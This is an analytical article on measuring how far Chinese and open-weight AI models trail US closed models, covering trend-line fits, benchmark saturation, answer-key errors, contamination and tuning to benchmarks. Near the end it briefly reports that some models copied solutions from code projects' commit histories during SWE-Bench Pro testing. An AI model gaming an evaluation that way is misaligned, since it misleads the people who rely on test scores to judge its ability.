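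1. On date *t*, the follower's line is at *a*<sub>F</sub> + *b*<sub>F</sub>*t*.
2. The leader's line was at the same score on a date *u*, where *a*<sub>L</sub> + *b*<sub>L</sub>*u* = *a*<sub>F</sub> + *b*<sub>F</sub>*t*.
3. Solving for *u* gives *u* = (*a*<sub>F</sub> − *a*<sub>L</sub> + *b*<sub>F</sub>*t*) / *b*<sub>L</sub>.
4. The backward-looking lag is *t* − *u* = [*a*<sub>L</sub> − *a*<sub>F</sub> + (*b*<sub>L</sub> − *b*<sub>F</sub>)*t*] / *b*<sub>L</sub>.

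The part in square brackets is the score gap on date *t*, so the lag is the score gap divided by the leader's pace. If the leader is 7 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, the lag is half a year. What happens next depends on the follower's pace:

| Follower's pace in points a year | What happens to the six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 14 | Stays at six months |
| 10.5 | Grows by three months a year |
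| 17.5 | Shrinks by three months a year, so the lines cross after two years |

In general, the lag grows by 1 − *b*<sub>F</sub>/*b*<sub>L</sub> months per month. The forward-looking lag is the same score gap divided by the follower's pace, which gives eight months for the follower that gains 10.5 points a year.

A trend line, unlike a first crossing, depends on how the scale spaces its scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a guide to the ECI, describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The Artificial Analysis index stops at 100. A straight line would eventually pass that limit, so scaling01 fits an S-shaped curve instead.

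### CAISI's fit

CAISI fits one line to US frontier models and another to Chinese frontier models, where a frontier model is one that beat every earlier model from the same country. It fits each line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. Both lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning.

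CAISI draws a 95% Working–Hotelling band around each line. On each date, the band extends √(2*F*) standard errors above and below the line, where *F* is the 95th percentile of an F distribution with 2 and *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, and *n* is the number of models in the fit. The band covers the whole line at once, so with twelve models it is about 29% wider than an ordinary 95% interval for the line's height on one date. CAISI rejects a proposed straight trend at the 95% level if any part of it falls outside the band. A single new model can fall outside the band without contradicting the fit, because models scatter around the line.

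Each band describes one country's line, not the gap between the two. If two parallel lines cannot be drawn, one inside each band, that is good evidence that the lag is changing. The lag may still be changing even if parallel lines do fit, because comparing two separate bands is a weak test of a difference in pace.

We can see this by applying CAISI's rule to the ECI scores that Epoch AI used in its September 2026 study of the frontier's pace. The US line rises by 13.9 points a year. The Chinese line depends on which models we include:

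| Chinese models in the fit | Pace in points a year | Lag on 16 July 2026, in months | Growth of the lag, in months per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 onward | 12.0 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 onward | 10.7 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 onward, without Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 3.7 |

CAISI's rule includes V3 because it came out after o1 and beat every earlier Chinese model. But V3 was not a reasoning model, so an analyst could reasonably start with R1, released 25 days later.

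With R1 as the start, the US line is steeper by 3.2 points a year, with a standard error of 1.2. A direct test of the two slopes rejects equal paces at the 95% level, even though parallel lines with a pace of 11.7 to 13.5 points a year fit inside both bands. With V3 included, the difference is only 1.9 points a year with a standard error of 1.3, and the test no longer rejects equal paces. Whether the data show a widening gap therefore depends on one model from December 2024. (The test also assumes that models scatter independently around the line, which is only roughly true of record-setters, since each has to beat the last.)

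All three lags in the table are much longer than the lag from matching models. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July with a score of 157.3 in this edition, and GPT-5.4 Pro, the first US model to score at least that high, came out 4.4 months earlier. The lag from the V3 line is 2.9 months longer. About 2.2 months of the difference arises because K3 scored 2.6 points above the Chinese line, and the rest because the US line passed K3's score about three weeks before GPT-5.4 Pro came out. Unlike the matched lag, which is specific to K3, the trend-line lag describes a typical Chinese record in July 2026.

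The two approaches can also give the same result. CAISI's May 2026 chart of the US and Chinese frontiers showed a typical US lead of roughly eight months, the same as the lag found by matching DeepSeek's V4-Pro with GPT-5.

### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI reported that in the first five months of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. But at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take 6.9 months.

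Both figures can be right because they come from different comparisons by Epoch. The 8-point gap is the average difference between the models' central scores. The four-month lag is based on Epoch's 5% cutoff for a match, which in effect adds a few points to the open-weight model's score.

If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, as it did for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a model that is actually 3.0 points worse scores higher about 5% of the time. Subtracting these 3 points from the 8 leaves 5, which is 4.3 months at 14 points a year.

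If a closed model counts as ahead whenever its central score is higher, the lag should be close to 6.9 months. Epoch gives six months for this stricter rule. Reworking the daily average from the scores and release dates in Epoch's table gives 7.0:

| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Average score gap | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
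| 27 January to 6 April | Kimi K2.5 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 7 to 19 April | GLM-5.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 20 April to 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Whole period | | 8.1 | 7.0 |

Epoch's description doesn't explain the one-month difference from its own figure. The table also shows the limits of converting points into months. The average score gap stayed within a point, while the lag ranged from 5.7 to 9.0 months. Dividing the score gap by the frontier's pace works for a long average, because fast and slow stretches of the leader's progress balance out, but it can be wrong by two months or more for a particular model.

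For converting a score gap into months, the strict rule is the right one, since the gap itself makes no allowance for error.

### Forecasts of when Chinese models will catch up

An analyst can extend the trend lines to forecast when one party will reach a given score or overtake the other. scaling01 did this in July 2026, just after Kimi K3 came out, and got opposite answers from two indices.

On the ECI, the US line was steeper than the Chinese one, so the lines never crossed. The backward-looking lag between them was 6.1 months and growing. The Chinese line reached 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that model's release.

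On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag between the trends was only 2.9 months. The trends had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027. scaling01 trusted this index less as a measure of general ability, because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight. Possible explanations for Chinese models' faster progress on it included training aimed at the kinds of task it tests and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

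Releases since then have supported the forecast of no catch-up on the ECI, at least on the American side. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, was at about 168 for 9 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the expected range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. Epoch had also just changed how it calculates the index, although this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

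Fable 5.2 also shows that a jump by the leader can distort the conversion from points to months. It scored about 17 points more than Kimi K3, which would be over 14 months at the old pace. But K3's backward-looking lag on 9 November, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, was 8.2 months. The American frontier had risen those 17 points at about 24 points a year.

The Chinese side of the forecast is harder to check. K3's score rose from scaling01's preliminary 155.5 to 157.3 in Epoch's September data, and none of the Chinese models released in the following month scored higher. K3 was 3.7 points short of 161. At the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 fitted to Moonshot, closing that gap would take just over three months, so Moonshot would reach 161 in late October 2026. That date is probably too early, because other models' scores rose as well. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 put at 160, scored 162.5 in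 the September data. If Mythos Preview's score rose by as much, the same calculation gives late December.

Two newer Chinese flagships, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, will provide a better test once they have ECI scores. Both appear in the 16 to 22 November edition of IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the Arena leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks models by users' votes in blind comparisons, so it can't show whether either model has reached an ECI score of 161.

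The forecast for the Artificial Analysis index has fared worse so far. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Moonshot would have to make up 18 points in about three months to overtake Anthropic on schedule, which looks very unlikely. The wider crossover, forecast for late 2027, is still possible. However, Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added. The July curves describe a different index, so analysts would have to refit them to make a fair comparison.

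Some evidence points the other way. In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A straight line through the last two figures would reach zero in November. But the 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and does not show how much earlier American models had reached 81.1. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and the analysis came out before Fable 5.2.

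### Breaks in trend

The main advantage of a trend line is that no single score or release date determines the estimated lag. Trend lines are also based on both parties' whole record, so they are better suited to measuring whether the lag is growing.

Smoothing is a weakness when a party's pace really changes. Epoch AI found that the frontier for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. A score gap of 8 points is therefore a lag of 16 months at the first pace and about seven months at the second. A single line through both periods would have a slope between the two and would be wrong for each.

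A recent break is the hardest to handle because only a few models have come out since. scaling01 acknowledges that a fitted line could put K3 at a disadvantage by hiding such a break, but argues that there have been only one or two breaks in about five years. The first came with reasoning models. The second, which is less certain, came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when models became much better at working as agents. Neither was related to model size, so scaling01 sees no reason for K3 to break the trend just because it is almost twice as large as V4-Pro.

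This is a fair argument against inferring a break from one model, but size is not the only possible cause. Tom's Hardware says that tighter US rules on renting advanced chips in other Asian countries and stronger defences against distillation could slow Chinese developers, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. A line fitted to earlier releases won't reflect these changes until they affect new models' scores.

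The models at the ends of a line have the most influence on its slope. scaling01 put Anthropic's pace at 25 ECI points a year with the estimated score for Mythos Preview and 18.1 without it. The choice of models also affects forecast dates. The three Chinese lines fitted to Epoch's September scores reach 161 in January, March and May 2027, depending only on whether the fit includes DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. scaling01's 90% band for that date runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, but it reflects the scatter around one line, not the choice of models. An analyst who publishes such a forecast should therefore repeat it with several start dates, and again without the newest model.

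## Benchmarks near their ceiling or floor

Trend lines and matched models both depend on better models getting higher scores. This stops happening near the top of a benchmark, where strong models all score close to the maximum (saturation), and near the bottom, where weak models all score close to zero or no better than guessing.

### How a ceiling hides the leader's progress

Suppose a leader's odds of answering a question correctly grow tenfold every year, and a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly eight months later. An evaluator runs both once a year on a test of 30 equally hard questions:

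| Months after the leader reaches 50% | Leader's expected score out of 30 | Follower's expected score out of 30 | Chance that the follower scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 5.3 | Under 1% |
| 12 | 27.3 | 20.5 | 2% |
| 24 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 36% |
| 36 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 87% |

The follower is eight months behind the leader in every row. By the last row, the leader is still improving as fast as before, but its score can't rise any further, so the two will usually tie.

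When several models tie at a perfect score, the measured lag depends on which of the leader's models the analyst counts from. Counting from the newest one makes the lag far too short, because any competent follower matches its score. Counting from the first model to get a perfect score can make the lag too long, because the backward-looking lag then grows every day and the follower can't reduce it, since its score can't rise.

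### Mathematics and science scores in July 2026

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on three sets of school competition mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For contrast, this section also includes ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
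|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (30 questions) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| PUMaC 2024 (55 questions) | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 (58 questions) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 95.5% |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | 21.4% | No score | 38.1% | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on SMT 2025, 2.3 months after Mythos Preview's release on 7 April. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released only 17 days after Mythos Preview, also beat it. Yet CAISI's overall results put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the US frontier and V4-Pro about eight. On ExploitBench, where no model was near the maximum, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

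The order of the models also changes from one mathematics test to the next. Mythos Preview came first on PUMaC, second on OTIS-AIME and last on SMT. Its SMT score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so GLM-5.2's lead of 2.8 points could easily be due to chance.

On OTIS-AIME one question is worth 3.3 points, but GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview are only 0.9 points apart, because CAISI seems to have averaged several runs. The scores and standard errors fit seven runs through the 30 questions, which would mean GLM-5.2 got 207 of 210 answers right and Mythos Preview got 209. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each answer, but they don't add questions. On GPQA Diamond the scores fit a single run in which GLM-5.2 got 181 questions right and Opus 4.8 got 180, so whether Z.ai had matched Opus 4.8 depends on one science question.

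Small details of the set-up matter just as much. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models on any of the three tests.

### The log-odds correction

A percentage point near the ceiling represents more progress than one in the middle. Analysts can correct for this by comparing odds. A model that scores 90% gets 9 answers right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 9. At 95% the odds are 19, about 2.1 times as high. At 50% the odds are 1, and multiplying them by 2.1 gives a score of 68%. Going from 90% to 95% is therefore about as large a step as going from 50% to 68%.

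The log-odds of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns equal ratios of odds into equal distances. Equal steps in log-odds starting from 50% lead to 68%, 82%, 90%, 95%, 97.7% and 98.9%. An analyst could use these scores as thresholds instead of every multiple of 5%.

The correction also helps in setting the margin within which two scores count as tied. With a three-point margin, the leader's odds can be 1.13 times the follower's when the follower scores 50%, but 2.6 times when the follower scores 95%, a large difference to count as a match.

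The correction stretches the scale but keeps scores in the same order, so every first crossing stays on the same date. It only affects calculations that use distances between scores, such as score gaps, margins, interpolation and trend lines.

Comparing odds also becomes unreliable near a benchmark's ceiling, where analysts most need it. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on OTIS-AIME, so its estimated odds are infinite. If the count of 210 answers is right, Mythos Preview's odds were 209, three times GLM-5.2's 69. With one more mistake, Mythos Preview's odds would have been 104, only 1.5 times GLM-5.2's.

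The standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)) for *n* questions. With 30 questions, it is 0.37 at a score of 50%, 0.84 at 95% and 1.8 at 99%. Moving from 90% to 95% raises the log-odds by only 0.75, which is less than the standard error at 95%. An evaluator would need about 760 questions to measure a model at 99% as precisely as 30 questions measure one at 50%.

Transforming the scores cannot show how the models would do on harder questions. Two models that both get nearly every school competition problem right may differ greatly in ability at research mathematics. Measuring that difference requires a harder test, which can then be placed on the same scale as the old one using IRT.

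### Errors in the answer key

If some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, its real ceiling is below 100%, and near that ceiling a few bad questions can matter more than the models' abilities. If eight of the 198 answers in GPQA Diamond's key were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score 190. GPT-5.5, with 189 right, would have made one real mistake, and GLM-5.2, with 181, would have made nine. GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly would then be about nine times GLM-5.2's, compared with about twice when calculated from the raw scores.

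Errors on this scale are common in harder benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must fix a reported fault in real software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, and so rejected correct fixes.

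A model that could fix every fairly described fault, but couldn't guess unstated requirements, would therefore score about 84%. The highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Anthropic later reached 93.9%, which required passing about 50 of the flawed problems. Models can pass some of these by guessing well or, as OpenAI found, by having seen the fixes in training. A follower that matches a score this high may have done so for reasons largely unrelated to coding ability.

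FrontierMath, Epoch AI's private set of mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* looked for the limit of what models could solve by running them repeatedly. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, including only one that no other run had solved. Epoch later corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, so the benchmark itself was probably responsible for part of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

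### Guessing and luck at the floor

Luck can also decide which developer reaches a score first when scores are near the floor. Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, originally had 50 research-level problems, and Epoch AI used 48 of them for scoring. In Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving six problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch noted that the difference was not statistically significant. A second run of GPT-5 Pro also solved six problems, but only four of them were the same as in the first run.

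Technical faults have a large effect here too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Grok 4 a score of 2%, or one problem solved. Connection errors interrupted its work on eight others, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong.

Luck can easily produce a first crossing. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 48 problems will solve about one on average, but it has a 7% chance of solving three or more, which would put it above a 5% threshold. If evaluators test ten such models, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is 52%.

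On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing. A model that guesses every answer on GPQA Diamond averages 25% and has about a 5% chance of reaching 30%. Before using log-odds on such a test, analysts should convert a score *s* into (*s* − 25)/75, so that 40% becomes 20%. Differences between models scoring near 25% are still mostly noise after this conversion.

### How long a benchmark stays useful

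Tier 4 went from the floor to the ceiling in 14 months:

| Model | Released | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | By July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 (October through the API) | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

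The launch figure comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. When Epoch launched Tier 4, it suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By 12 September 2026, AI models had solved every problem at least once and Epoch had declared the benchmark saturated.

The correction explains part of the jump between March and June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the 12 June version corrected twelve of the 50 problems and removed seven. A model that solved all the sound problems in the original set and no others would have scored about 62%. A score of 38% therefore represents more ability on the original version than on the corrected one, so an analyst can't take the leader's date from one version and the follower's from the other.

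Epoch scores models on 41 of the 43 remaining problems, so each problem is worth 2.4 points. Astra missed only one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Fable 5 at 87.8%, or 36 problems, but 量子位 gives it 90.2%, or 37. With a threshold of 90%, whether closed models first crossed it in June or in September depends on that one problem. The choice of date would change every later follower's lag by nearly three months.

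Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős for *FrontierMath Erdős*, the next benchmark in the series. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so the benchmark needs no answer key. Astra solved two, or 3%, which is near the floor. A follower could match that score by solving any two problems, even if they were much easier than the two Astra solved. For now, Tier 4 is too easy to measure the gap between the strongest models, and *FrontierMath Erdős* is too hard.

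Coding benchmarks have been just as short-lived. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later, recommending SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

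The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better, especially open-weight ones. A leading developer has an interest in retiring a test on which others have caught up. But OpenAI published detailed examples of the faults, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", so the case for retiring it doesn't depend only on OpenAI's claims.

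### When the follower arrives too late

A benchmark that the leader has saturated can still measure the lag of a follower with a mid-range score. The date when the leader first crossed 60%, for instance, is fixed, so an evaluator who is still running the test can measure the lag at 60% when a follower gets there. A co-creator of SWE-bench made a similar point on Hacker News, where he called the Verified set saturated at 93.9% but said that anyone below that score still had room to improve.

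Evaluators often stop testing new models when the leader reaches the ceiling, so the longest lags go unmeasured. On Epoch AI's IKEA furniture benchmark, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. If Epoch had stopped testing when the leader reached 80%, open-weight models would have had time to match only the thresholds that the leader passed in the first three months. A lag longer than ten months, such as the 14 months that open models took to match GPT-4, could not have appeared at all.

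Changing to a new benchmark or version restarts the record. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, runs a public dashboard of model scores. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the dashboard would switch from SWE-bench Verified because the best models were approaching the ceiling. Epoch kept SWE-bench Verified but rebuilt its harness in February 2026, which raised scores significantly. Epoch's default chart now leaves out all earlier results.

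Even a small revision can favour one developer. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the original Tier 4 problems. It regraded old answers to one and reran the other on every model that had scored over 10%. Only OpenAI models gained points. GPT-5.2 Pro gained on both problems, which together were worth 4.2 points.

For these reasons, a long series of lags can't rest on a single benchmark. Analysts can join several short series on a fitted scale, but only if enough models have scores on both the old and new tests. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, Epoch at first added scores on the corrected version for only some notable models.

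Old leaders are also harder to retest than old followers. Anyone can still download an open-weight model from 2024 and run it on a revised benchmark, but outsiders can't run a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it. Lags measured on the revised benchmark may therefore be too short.

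## Leaked test questions and tuning to benchmarks

A model's score can overstate its ability if the test questions were in its training data or if its developer trained it for that particular test. If leaked questions or tuning raise the follower's scores more than the leader's, the measured lag is too short.

### Three explanations for the same score

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. It often happens by accident, when developers collect web pages that discuss a benchmark. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), developers usually guard against this by removing training text that shares too many word sequences with a benchmark, and sometimes also text that is close to it in meaning. A forum post that explains an answer in different words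 may still get through.

Benchmark-targeted tuning means training or selecting a model to do well on particular known tests. A developer can do this without the real questions by training on imitations of them. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. Leading US developers pay enormous sums for new environments, and the developers following them, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index that someone can turn into an environment or imitate with one.

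The remaining explanation is that the model really is good at this kind of task. Tuning can contribute to that, since a model that has practised thousands of imitation software repairs may well have become better at repairing software. What matters is how far the improvement carries over to other tests:

| Reason for the high score | Score on new questions of the same type | Score on a differently designed test of the same skill |
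|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions or answers | Falls | Falls |
| Tuning to the test | Mostly holds up | Falls |
| Real skill | Holds up | Holds up |

Most scores probably owe something to all three.

### Converting false points into months

Suppose the leader's scores are *e*<sub>L</sub> points too high, the follower's are *e*<sub>F</sub> points too high, and the leader's frontier rises by *r* points a month. Then

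measured lag ≈ true lag + (*e*<sub>L</sub> − *e*<sub>F</sub>)/*r*.

If scores rise by 14 ECI points a year, inflating the follower's scores by three points shortens the measured lag by about 2.6 months. The same inflation in the leader's scores lengthens the lag by that amount, because the leader seems to have reached each score earlier than it did. If both sets of scores are equally inflated, the errors cancel.

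For a single model, the effect depends on when the leader released its models. Here is Kimi K2.6's lag behind closed models on the day of its release, under three assumptions about the scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table:

| Assumption | True lag in months |
|---|---|
| All the scores are right | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.6's score is 3 points too high | 8.4 |
| Every closed model's score is 3 points too high | 2.4 |

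On a single benchmark, the effect of a leak also depends on how quickly scores rise with capability. If a leak adds eight percentage points to a follower's score of around 50%, the measured lag shrinks by about 3.4 months on a test with WeirdML's slope but only 1.3 months on one with ARC-AGI's steeper slope. The effect on an index of dozens of tests is much smaller, unless developers have tuned their models to many of the tests.

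### A fresh copy of an old test

One way to measure contamination is to write a new version of a public test and see which models' scores fall. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write similar problems without help from any language model, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. For each problem, the writers saw three GSM8k examples and had to write a new problem that took a specified number of steps to solve. Other people then solved it without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. The final set contained 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

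The comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- People with 15 minutes to work solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models from before GSM8k's contamination could have affected them, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets.

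Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whereas the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops (*r*² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

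In 2024, contamination mostly favoured followers. Its effect on time-to-match was probably smaller than an 8% drop would imply, because a party usually first crosses a threshold with one of its strongest models, and the strongest models showed little overfitting. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept only its largest model's training data free of test questions. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

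This reassurance applies to easy tests. A leaked answer helps most on a question the model couldn't otherwise solve, and a model has to solve such questions to set a record on a hard benchmark.

### Closed models had memorised answers too

By 2026, the leading closed models showed clear signs of contamination on a harder test. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, and found that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description never clearly asked for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

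Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, contamination raised its score by about as much as half a year of progress would. This is an upper limit, because the model may have solved some of them by guessing well.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three closed models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to vary its approach. All three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the task description and the fix.

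We can't tell from the audit whether contamination made the measured lag too long or too short, because OpenAI didn't include any open-weight models. The tasks come from 12 public code projects that many developers use for training, so open-weight models have probably seen them as well. It would be useful to run the same procedure on open-weight models too.

OpenAI also tried this procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended as a replacement. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Removing benchmark questions from the training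 data would not have prevented this, because the models could find the answers during the test.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Developers can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It found that the organisers had let a few developers test unreleased models privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score among them will be about two standard errors too high on average.

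Developers can also train on the questions and votes they receive from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased leaderboard data from zero to 70% of a model's training data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

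Using new questions may not remove all the inflation in scores. Chatbot Arena users can ask new questions every day, so memorised answers are of limited use there, but a developer can still tune a model to the kinds of questions users ask and the kinds of answers they prefer.

The effect on the lag could go either way. Meta was a follower with open-weight models, and selecting the best of 27 versions would make its lag look shorter. The training data went mainly to closed developers, which would make open-weight models look further behind. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

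### DeepSeek V4-Pro on two sets of tests

The best-known dispute about the choice of tests concerns DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then 2.6 and 1.6 months old. On CAISI's own suite, it was similar to GPT-5, which was 8.5 months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, so DeepSeek had not exaggerated that score, and the disagreement is mainly about which tests to use.

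These are CAISI's results, with the two held-out tests first:

| Benchmark | Access | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% (estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
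| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics tests (average) | Public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 98% |

On the first three benchmarks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. On the other six, V4-Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. V4-Pro therefore looks level with Opus 4.6 on most of the public tests but well behind on both held-out ones, as we would expect if V4-Pro had benefited from leaks or tuning.

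Two other results in the table count against that explanation. V4-Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of hacking challenges, even though it is public. And GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model from OpenAI, scored only one point lower than V4-Pro on SWE-bench Verified and three points lower on PortBench. If V4-Pro's low score on PortBench shows that DeepSeek tuned it to SWE-bench Verified, then GPT-5.4 mini's low score would show that OpenAI did the same.

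PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than SWE-bench Verified does. GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, both closed models, are 6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but 19 points apart on PortBench. GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests are too close to saturation to separate the four models.

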